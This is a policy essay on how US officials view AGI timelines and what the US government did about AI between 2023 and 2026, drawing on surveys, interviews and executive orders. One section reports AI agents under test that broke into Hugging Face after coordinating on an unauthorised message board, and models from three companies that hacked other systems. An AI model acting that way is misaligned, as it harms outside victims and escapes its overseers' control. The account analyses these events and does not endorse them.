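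The survey only partly supports this. IST measured what people thought, not what their institutions did, and the respondents described colleagues who did not share their views. One wrote that the US national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI", and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report near-universal agreement in the written answers that the sector underestimates the pace of AI progress. If they are right, a minority of specialists has reached a verdict but their institutions have not, because everybody else does not yet believe the warning. IST cannot rule this out, because it surveyed so few people who do not work on AI.

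It is also unclear whether respondents wanted their institutions to do anything drastic. They could rank three top threats from AI, and 72% included deliberate misuse by adversaries, while 39% included people gradually handing over control to AI systems. On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Most (61%) wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Only 10% would prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. A government that followed these preferences would test AI systems more thoroughly and keep them away from nuclear launch decisions, but it might not slow AI development at all.

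A vocal minority also objected to the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". One wrote that they were not useful concepts for policy, and others accused companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. These critics might well support many of the same preparations, but they would not consider the lack of an AGI policy a failure.

### Local officials and legislators

Surveys of other officials provide much less information about timelines. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, had a better sample than IST's, but their main questions covered AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, not the date of AGI. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys American officials, drew random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials. In 2022, 524 of them completed the survey, and a separate sample of 504 did so in 2023, after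 the release of ChatGPT.

Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. But across both surveys combined, 57% of officials thought their own local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make any. The share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share expecting it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. Their expectations about specific effects up to 2050, such as those on jobs and surveillance, did not change significantly. Hatz and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to state or federal officials, and the answers are now more than three years old.

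No survey has come to light in which members of Congress, British MPs or European officials say when they expect AGI, though one may exist. The published results of the surveys that do cover politicians and their staff concern other matters:

- The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said that AI informs their views on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026).
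- In a survey of congressional aides, 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI, as the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports.
- YouGov surveyed British MPs for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). It found that 44% were optimistic about AI, but barely 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

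Penta's survey shows that pollsters can reach many federal policymakers. Adding one question about AGI to a survey of that size would fill much of the gap.

The closest thing to a survey of Congress is a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *What Washington Says About AGI*. Its author had one AI model search for every member's public statements on AI and another score how seriously each member took AGI. Only about 20 members scored highly, and the search found no substantial quotes from another 151. The author calls the scores noisy, and the standard for a high score seems inconsistent. One Republican scored highly for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology could also say. About a third of the high scorers talked mainly or only about losing a race with China.

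Public statements are a poor guide to private belief. A member of Congress may expect AGI by 2030 but not talk about it because they don't think it would win votes. Officials can also mention a forecast without endorsing it. In February 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked the British government when it thought superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His answer shows that he knew of the forecast, but not whether ministers believed it.

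### Answers that cost nothing

Officials don't have to act on their survey answers. An official can tell IST that AGI is likely by 2032 and go back to work on a ten-year plan that ignores that forecast. The answers may also be less settled than they look. Nineteen of the 111 respondents gave at least one set of forecast years in an impossible order, such as a 90% year earlier than their 50% year. Two had probably mixed up the labels. The other 17 may have been careless, but some had perhaps never put numbers on their expectations before.

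Anonymity makes it easier to be honest, but it also means that nobody has to defend an answer. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in its press release that its respondents' strong support for mandatory regulation has not led to many public calls for it. (The 93% figure it relies on comes from the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions.) Respondents may fear for their careers, which would suggest that institutions suppress a belief their staff already hold. Or they may support regulation only mildly and have other things to do, which would suggest that the belief was never strong enough to matter.

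Officials' agreement with a statement about AI is also weak evidence that they consider the issue a priority. In IST's survey, 87% of respondents thought that AI could infer sensitive information from public data, but only 6% put this among their top three threats. In one question, IST made respondents choose between priorities by dividing 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. Most spread the points over nearly all six. AI with software and cybersecurity received an average of 22 points, and the other five averages were all within two points of an equal share. Preparation for AGI was not one of the six, so even this question does not show what respondents would give up for it.

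## How officials who expected powerful AI soon explain their restraint

As Lee noted, Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's adviser on AI, thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Soon after leaving the White House in January 2025, Buchanan contacted Ezra Klein, and in March he appeared on The Ezra Klein Show to discuss what the administration had done about it. Unlike IST's respondents, who were anonymous and many of whom had little power, Buchanan had worked at the centre of AI policy for years, and Klein could ask him why he hadn't done more.

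Klein thought the administration's measures did not match the forecast. People told him that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away, but they were vague about what anyone should do. In his summary of Buchanan's answers, the administration had done very little to hold the technology back, everything was voluntary, and it had asked companies only to share safety data.

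The data-sharing was in fact mandatory. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said the administration had used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make companies hand over their safety test results. He added that, according to one chief executive, complying took about one employee-day a year. He meant this as a defence of the rule, but it also supports Klein, because one day's work a year is a very light burden for a company that may be about to build AGI.

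### Leaving it to the next administration

Buchanan told Klein that powerful AI was not going to arrive while Biden's team was in office, so the team had built a foundation for its successors. This is a reasonable answer for measures that a new administration could start and finish in time. But if powerful AI was due in 2027 or 2028, any measure that took four years had to begin in 2024 at the latest.

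Buchanan's experience suggests that policy changes in Washington take a long time. He and a few colleagues arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power was central to AI, as several of them had already argued in print. The export controls on advanced chips still took until October 2022, even though Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported them. In one meeting, someone addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the people in the room were dealing with practice.

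A foundation is also useful only if the next administration wants it. Trump repealed the requirement to share test results. Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, three months before his team left office, and a year later Buchanan did not know what had happened to it.

This reason probably involves some hindsight too. Before the November 2024 election, Buchanan could not have known that his side would lose. If it had won, AI arriving in 2027 or 2028 would have come during its own next term. He told Klein that the AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, was meant to prepare the next team "whether it was us or someone else". The election result therefore explains why Biden's officials will not deal with AGI themselves, but not why they prepared so little for it.

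### Acting without a plan

Buchanan defended the lack of a 14-point plan as a matter of humility, saying officials should understand what they are doing, and why, before acting. Klein wondered whether people were not thinking creatively enough.

A government without a plan can hire people to write one. Buchanan estimates that the administration hired more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI capacity. Even a few dozen of them could have drafted options for a crisis in 2027 without committing anyone to act on them.

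Sullivan also found few usable ideas. After leaving office, he asked his research assistants at Harvard for articles that worked through the real risks and opportunities of AI, and he said there was not much. This is a fair criticism of outside experts, but Sullivan ran the National Security Council's staff for four years and could have asked them for the same analysis.

The appeal to humility fits badly with the administration's record on chips. Buchanan says that in 2021 he believed his hypotheses about computing power but could not prove them to anyone. The government acted on them anyway and got some details wrong, which officials corrected as they went along. In hindsight, Buchanan would have used the 2023 rules' measure of chip performance from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, a couple of years earlier.

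Governments have acted on much weaker evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Dick Cheney, George W. Bush's vice president, held that the government had to act even on a remote chance that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon. Sanger and Volz recalled this "1 percent doctrine" in a *New York Times* article in September 2026. But the response to the attacks also shows the risk of acting in haste. Sullivan says the attacks produced the Patriot Act, "in part for good and in part for ill". Humility is a weaker reason to delay measures that officials can correct later, such as the chip controls.

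### The measures that seemed safe

Buchanan did defend two early steps to Klein. He called the chip controls robustly good because they bought time, and he thought the safety institute would help any later administration manage the technology.

Buchanan later told ChinaTalk that the chip controls made sense without any assumption about AGI. Officials justified them by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking first, and very powerful AI after that. Not depending on AGI is a strength of the policy, but it also makes the controls weak evidence that the government was preparing for AGI, because Buchanan's colleagues could approve them without sharing his forecast. If proposals generally succeed this way, officials with short timelines will mostly win approval for measures their colleagues would accept anyway, and measures that only make sense on short timelines will fail.

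Gaining time also achieves nothing by itself. In November 2026, on GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan argued that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. If the country wastes its lead in computing power, he said, "we get zero points". A month earlier, Sullivan had estimated the American lead at about six months and warned against sacrificing safety to stay ahead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Six months is enough time to carry out existing plans, but probably not to write a law, pass it and hire the people to enforce it.

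By September 2026 Buchanan sounded less patient. He told Sanger and Volz that when development is exponential "there are only two ways to respond: too early or too late", and that the world had missed its chance to be too early. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR measured, it would have grown about nineteenfold in the eighteen months since he spoke to Klein. At that rate, a rule written for one level of ability would fit for a few months at most.

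This is hard to reconcile with waiting for understanding, because in Buchanan's later view, officials who wait until they understand an exponential process will always be too late. He may have changed his mind, as many people did that year. But if there was a time when the world could have acted too early, he was in the White House for part of it. The remark is also an exaggeration, because some measures don't depend on AI reaching a particular level. A government that trains inspectors two years before it needs them wastes some salaries, which is a much smaller mistake than training them two years late.

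### Getting ahead of the president

Until June 2026, Michael Garcia was associate chief of policy at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. He told Sanger and Volz that officials had "a fear of getting ahead of the president". Other former officials said that some people in the White House and elsewhere in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross Trump. In September 2026, Trump was asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said he had none, and that he worried about what would happen if the United States did not win.

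These are probably the clearest reports of officials keeping quiet about something they think the government should do, but they are second-hand and concern safety rather than timelines. Someone could want stricter security for AI models without expecting AGI before 2040.

Garcia also said that when technology executives heard about a possible new policy, some called the president to complain, and the policy was then changed or dropped. He said this discouraged officials from developing new policy. A few calls may therefore stop many proposals, including some that officials never write. Garcia did not name any executives or policies, so nobody can check how often this happened.

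Biden's officials faced lobbying too, and Buchanan calls it a key part of how the government makes decisions. Nvidia and other large companies disliked the chip controls, but the controls survived. Buchanan says that Sullivan, the White House aide Bruce Reed and Biden always protected his team. Lobbyists are probably most effective when the president is willing to side with them against his own staff.

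Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who sits on several AI and cybersecurity subcommittees, said that AI moves too fast for lawmakers to keep up easily, and proposed regular briefings. Sanger and Volz add that no committee is well placed to take the lead, because AI affects jobs, the military and much else. Buchanan had noticed the same problem in the executive branch.

Briefings would help, but lack of knowledge is only one obstacle. Lawmakers and aides in both parties said that, until that September, many members cared about AI mainly because voters disliked the data centres being built near them. A member who learned that AI was improving quickly would still face voters concerned about data centres. Sullivan said that AI demonstrations had impressed him while he was in office, but that Congress usually acts only after real-world effects such as an attack or job losses.

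### Planning for several possible futures

Sullivan was less sure than Buchanan that powerful AI would come soon. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution recorded in summer 2025, he told host Nathan Labenz that powerful AI within a couple of years was "a distinct possibility" and that governments should make decisions on that basis. But he was not sure it would come even by 2030, because very capable people disagreed about it.

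He sorts the effects of AI into security, the economy, society and existential questions, which include both human extinction and an AI utopia. For the first three, he thinks the government should act if there are concrete steps it could take, and otherwise leave things alone. He said he took the existential questions seriously but felt less able to give definite answers about them, and called them too imponderable for now.

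Labenz objected that this order of work seemed to assume longer timelines. Sullivan replied that it would be right even if the *AI 2027* scenario came true, because a government that deals with concrete risks builds "muscles" that it can use on larger ones. This is partly convincing, since better defences against human hackers would also help against AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. But a government that spent two years improving unemployment insurance would have learned almost nothing about how to verify a treaty limiting AI development.

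Sullivan wanted the government to prepare tools in advance and decide later whether to use them. This keeps the option value of waiting, and it suits someone who thinks short timelines are possible but not certain. In a PBS interview, he described an article he wrote with Tal Feldman that lays out eight possible futures for AI and competition with China. In the first, superintelligence is close. He is willing to consider short timelines, but planning for eight futures leaves less attention for each.

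He also stressed how little control the government has over AI. With three days left in office, he phoned reporters to warn that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe. He pointed out that private companies were developing it outside government and its security clearances, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). But governments regulate drugs and aircraft that private companies develop, and the Biden administration had compelled AI companies to hand over test results, although it lacked a law that the next president could not easily revoke.

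In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, Bill Clinton's secretary of the navy said the Pentagon did not need a wake-up call about AI but did need to get out of bed. He considers the national security establishment "quite content to be reactive and passive". A country that uses AI to repair its software before anyone attacks it gains a large advantage, but only if it moves first, so delay is harmful whether or not AGI is near. Danzig also warns against relying on a future "messianic" AGI instead of the uneven breakthroughs that already exist, which suggests that expecting AGI can give officials a bad reason to wait. He left government long ago, so he is explaining other people's restraint rather than his own.

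Dean Ball spent four months at the White House science office in 2025, a period that The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* covers. He worries that bad early rules would be hard to repeal, which is another form of the argument from humility. But he expects superintelligence to take 20 years, which leaves much more time to wait than Buchanan's forecast does.

The table sets out the reasons that these officials gave or described, with the main weakness of each.

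| Reason | Who gives it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time in office | Buchanan | Slow measures had to start before he left |
| No agreed remedy | Buchanan, Sullivan, Ball | Officials could have drafted plans without adopting them |
| No authority | Sullivan; Sanger and Volz on Congress | The government did compel companies to share test results |
| Career risk | Garcia, by implication | He describes fear but no actual punishment |
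| Pressure from above | Garcia and other former officials | The officials under pressure have not spoken publicly |
| Pressure from industry | Garcia, Buchanan | The chip controls survived it |

The evidence on career risk is especially thin. Buchanan says a political activist got the National Security Agency's chief AI officer fired, but he does not connect the firing to anything the officer had said about AI.

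### Did they really believe it?

Perhaps these officials held back because they never fully believed what they said. On this view, someone who really expected AI to overturn the balance of power within three years would have demanded that the government nationalise the AI companies or shut them down. Klein's interview was titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, but it showed only that one former adviser thought AGI was coming.

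That demand also assumes that nationalising or banning would help. Someone who sincerely expects powerful AI soon could oppose a crash programme because it might start a race with China, as Mitre warned. People who sincerely believe in a threat may also take only modest action against it. Sullivan's team knew that the United States depended on China for rare earths, metals that many industries need, and that China was using this dependence as a weapon. Nobody thinks Sullivan's belief in that threat was insincere, yet in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* he says that the team took a whole list of sensible steps and the weakness remained. He blames the difficulty of intervening in markets, China's countermoves and, in the end, "not enough alacrity".

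What officials would have done with fewer constraints helps show why they held back. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, asked Buchanan to imagine that he had been free to take big risks without worrying about lawsuits. Buchanan said he would have competed with China faster and more aggressively, with tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and more staff to enforce them. He thought the government should manage extreme domestic risks such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks through regulation, but he would hesitate to regulate much more than that. He did not describe any plan to slow AI development that his superiors had rejected.

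His answer suggests that he believed in powerful AI but worried most about China getting it first. That belief affected policy, since it was part of why he pushed for the chip controls. Tighter controls would also help keep American AI firms ahead, which fits the AI Now Institute's view of the US government as the industry's chief enabler. Buchanan's response to the warning seems to have been limited more by his priorities than by disbelief or a failure to act.

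Sullivan's case is harder to judge. If he thought short timelines had perhaps a 10% chance, modest preparations without drastic measures were roughly justified. But he never gave a number, and "a distinct possibility" could mean 5% or 40%. The best evidence that he was personally concerned is that he read *AI 2027*, sent it to many people and phoned some of them to ask how right it was, but the scenario came out in April 2025, three months after he left office.

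Records from inside the government would help distinguish these explanations. An official whom others held back should have left rejected drafts, refused budget requests or unanswered memos about preparing for AGI. An official who believed only shallowly that powerful AI was coming soon would have left few of these. One who believed it but cared more about China would have left many such documents, but they would be about chips. It would also help to know whether officials changed their plans when their forecasts changed, and what other work they gave up to make room for AI.

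Buchanan and Sullivan might have expected AI to transform every profession by 2028, but their own offices had barely started to use it. Buchanan says that AI models were not available on government computers, even on unclassified networks, during his whole time at the White House. Sullivan worked on AI policy every day but used the tools far less than he does now.

### Who speaks, and when

Most officials speak frankly only when they are about to leave or have left. Sullivan gave his starkest warning in his last week in office. Buchanan gave a long public interview while still in office, but CSIS (2024), the think tank that hosted it, treated it as the administration's "exit interview" on AI. Garcia's remarks appeared three months after he left his agency. By then they may all have felt freer to speak, but they also no longer had to act on what they said.

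Their memories may have changed as well. In late 2025 Buchanan said many of the hypotheses he had brought to the White House had come true. Someone who feels vindicated may remember being more certain than he was and forget the proposals that now look foolish. Sullivan told Schneider he needed distance from the job before he could say what he had learned from it.

Former officials also have reputations to protect, and some have new interests. Klein introduced Buchanan in March 2025 as someone with no connection to an AI lab. By the end of that year, Buchanan was writing a book about AI and, as he disclosed to ChinaTalk, advising Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. He now benefits if people think superintelligence is near and that he saw it coming, though this does not show that he misled Klein.

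People still in office say much less. The White House would not make its main AI policymakers available to Sanger and Volz. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke at a conference that September about balancing innovation with security but did not directly address the AI agents that had broken into other companies' networks.

All these witnesses are American. The accounts of Biden's White House come from the people who ran its AI policy and are proud of it, and they describe support from above. The main account of Trump's comes from a man who had left a lower-ranking job, and he describes fear. The two administrations may really have differed in this way, but junior officials from Biden's Commerce Department might also remember proposals that were dropped after a phone call.

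## What the United States government did, 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an order that legally required anyone training an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the Commerce Department and share the results of safety tests. The Trump administration repealed this requirement. After two alarming events in 2026, it asked frontier AI developers to do some similar things voluntarily, but by early December 2026 no later federal measure had required as much of them as Biden's order.

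### Biden's measures and their partial repeal

Because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department could compel companies to report, but it could not stop them from releasing a model, however badly the tests went. Biden's administration also set up the AI Safety Institute inside the agency that develops technical standards. The institute tested some models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. The national security memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the companies' main contact in government for such tests. The memorandum's deadlines applied only to federal agencies, which Biden told to adopt AI faster and to guard against its dangers.

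Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the government's power to demand test results. He kept the institute and its specialists, who could interpret such results. His administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

In July 2025 Trump published an AI Action Plan and signed three related orders. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, the plan depends on removing rules the White House thinks slow AI down, including environmental ones. In the preamble, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on controlling AI, so the administration had not dismissed the dangers entirely. But it gave agencies a list of rules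 to look for and repeal, and AI companies no new duties.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

While the federal government was withdrawing, some states were writing their own rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These laws are the best evidence that American government can impose binding requirements on frontier AI developers, although neither lets an official halt the training of a model. Other state laws have little to do with how soon AGI might arrive. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate.

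Trump and his allies tried to override the state laws three times in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99–1 against a pause on state AI laws. Early in December, Trump officials and Republican lawmakers failed to get similar legislation into a defence bill that Congress had to pass (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*). On 11 December Trump signed an order that sought to limit state regulation of AI.

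A president cannot cancel state laws alone, so the order works indirectly. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws that interfere with federal policy, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025). It also told the attorney general to form a team to challenge state laws in court. The team could argue that a law regulates commerce between states or conflicts with existing federal rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. The order also restricts some federal funding for states. It required Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would replace conflicting state laws with one federal standard, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

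A single national standard is a reasonable aim, since fifty different sets of reporting rules would cost companies money without making anyone much safer. But the administration was trying to remove the states' rules before Congress had passed anything to replace them. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

### The testing order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. This alarmed officials who had shown little interest in regulating AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access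 to frontier models* reports that officials also briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and that an early draft would have required testing before release.

By May the draft order was voluntary and allowed the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and several companies planned to send executives to the ceremony. He cancelled the signing because he feared the order would "get in the way of" the American lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a version that allowed only 30 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

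Under the signed order, a developer may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be covered. A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. According to Sanger and Volz, the order also exempts open-source models, including the many that Chinese firms release. The government therefore gets no early look at these models, which would be among the hardest to withdraw because anyone can download and adapt them.

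Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried about how much it leaves to the NSA's director. He thought the government could use the order against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products, and Anthropic had sued. A company that sells to the government may therefore find a voluntary test hard to refuse. The law firm Taft wrote in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation may become normal in the industry.

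The order is still narrow. It concerns cyberattacks, a danger officials could already see, and would make sense even to someone who expected no AGI this century. The White House also said that it was not overseeing all new models.

### From Hugging Face to the accord

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

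This was the kind of visible failure that people worried about losing control of AI had predicted, and its victim was outside the company responsible. More than 1,300 computer scientists had called on the industry to slow down and the government to step in, but Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington by mid-September. David Sacks, who was no longer Trump's AI adviser but still had influence, dismissed Coxon's resignation as part of a media operation meant to frighten the public. Jensen Huang blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new fears. Trump's remark that he had no concerns about extinction came the same week.

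The administration then moved quickly. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
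- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an external auditor to check them independently
- a committee of independent board members to oversee all of this and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. By then, models from three of the signatories had done so or tried to. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

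The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and 17 days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. Its timing fits the companies' change of mind at least as well as it fits the attack. An election was also five weeks away. The public record does not show which of the three mattered most to Trump.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term now covers any AI in federal documents. From then on, counts of how often American officials mention superintelligence will badly overstate how seriously they take it.

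### New bodies and first deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer are also members, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Members this senior could change policy quickly if they agreed. Trump asked them both to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans, but he did not say which comes first.

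The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The third is close to what Kokotajlo and Christiano worry about, so the government probably does not dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

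The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Unlike the other new bodies, it belongs to a department that can take people to court. But its founding memorandum mainly covers misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (National Law Review, 2026). The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit that focus well, since no person seems to have told the agents to carry it out. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, which tends to slow cases down and gives companies' lawyers another office to appeal to. The task force also takes over the work of an AI task force announced in January 2026, presumably the team that Trump had ordered to sue states over their AI laws. The same officials may therefore end up both prosecuting misuse of AI and challenging state AI laws in court.

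On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and set the accord's first dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors will therefore work for up to a month with little to measure a company against, though they may help to write the standards.

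Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might be sued for deceiving the public, but no official has clear power to punish a company that openly misses a deadline.

The table sets out what each measure requires.

| Measure | What it requires | By when | Who can enforce it |
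|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Developers report large training runs and safety tests | From early 2024 until January 2025 | Commerce Department |
| Security memorandum, October 2024 | Agencies test and adopt AI | Various dates | The president, over agencies |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Agencies find and repeal rules | No single date | The president, over agencies |
| Order on state laws, December 2025 | Officials list state laws and challenge them in court | List within 90 days | Courts decide the cases |
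| Testing order, June 2026 | Agencies build a cyber test; developers may submit models | Test by 1 August 2026 | The president, over agencies |
| Accord, September 2026 | Companies set up controls, audits and board oversight | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Nobody directly |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Officials coordinate policy and report | 12 February 2027 | The president |
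| Justice Department task force, November 2026 | Prosecutors coordinate AI cases | No date | Justice Department, under existing laws |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Since January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties | From 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |

The government responded quickly to the events of 2026 by its usual standards. Trump signed the testing order about two months after the Mythos announcement, whereas Buchanan and his colleagues needed well over a year to get chip controls through. But Trump could move quickly largely because he asked for little. A voluntary agreement doesn't need a vote in Congress or formal rule-making, and nobody has reason to challenge it in court.

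It may still be slow compared with AI progress. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 2.4-fold in the 168 days between the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and the accord's first deadline.

### The argument about China

Trump cancelled the May signing for fear of losing the lead to China, which is also the administration's most common reason for leaving AI companies alone. Bessent gave the same reason for overriding state laws, telling reporters, "It is pass/fail versus China."

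Sanger and Volz describe the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. In each pair of invented numbers used to illustrate this, the first is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
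| United States slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows down, the United States gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better in either case, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down.

This conclusion depends on how dangerous a race is. Suppose that even one country racing could cause a disaster that harms both, and that the expected harm to each is 2. Every outcome in which either country races is then worse by 2 for both.

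| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| United States races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The United States should still race if China does, since 0 is better than −1. But if China slows down, the United States now does better by slowing down too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. With these numbers, it should slow down whenever it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. Technology for verifying agreements becomes very valuable, because it could raise that likelihood.

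The first table roughly fits Trump's stated view, since he does not expect a catastrophe. The second is closer to Kokotajlo's or Christiano's view. People who seem to disagree about China may therefore mostly disagree about how dangerous AI is. But someone who accepts the danger and considers China untrustworthy or impossible to monitor would still want to race.

Both tables also treat the choice as a single move, but the two countries can watch each other for years and respond. This makes cooperation easier unless a short lead is enough to win for good. The tables include only two speeds, but most of the measures that the administration rejected or weakened would barely have slowed anyone down. Biden's reporting rule, for example, took one company about a day's work a year. The May draft gave the government 60 more days than the signed order did. If the American lead is about six months,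 as Sullivan estimated, a 60-day delay could use up at most a third of it, and a company could keep training its next model in the meantime. The China argument is a poor one against audits and incident reports, though it is a serious one against a long halt by the United States alone.

### Congress, voters and campaign money

Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) points out that only Congress could make the June testing compulsory. Congress had not done so. No single congressional committee is responsible for AI, and Sanger and Volz say past efforts to examine its consequences led to hearings and alarmed statements but little else. After Coxon resigned, Democrats proposed creating a select committee on AI if they won the House.

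They did win it, along with the Senate, on 3 November. By then AI was unpopular. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said it would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

Two networks of political groups spent heavily in the election to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and Amodei, wants stricter rules.

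| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

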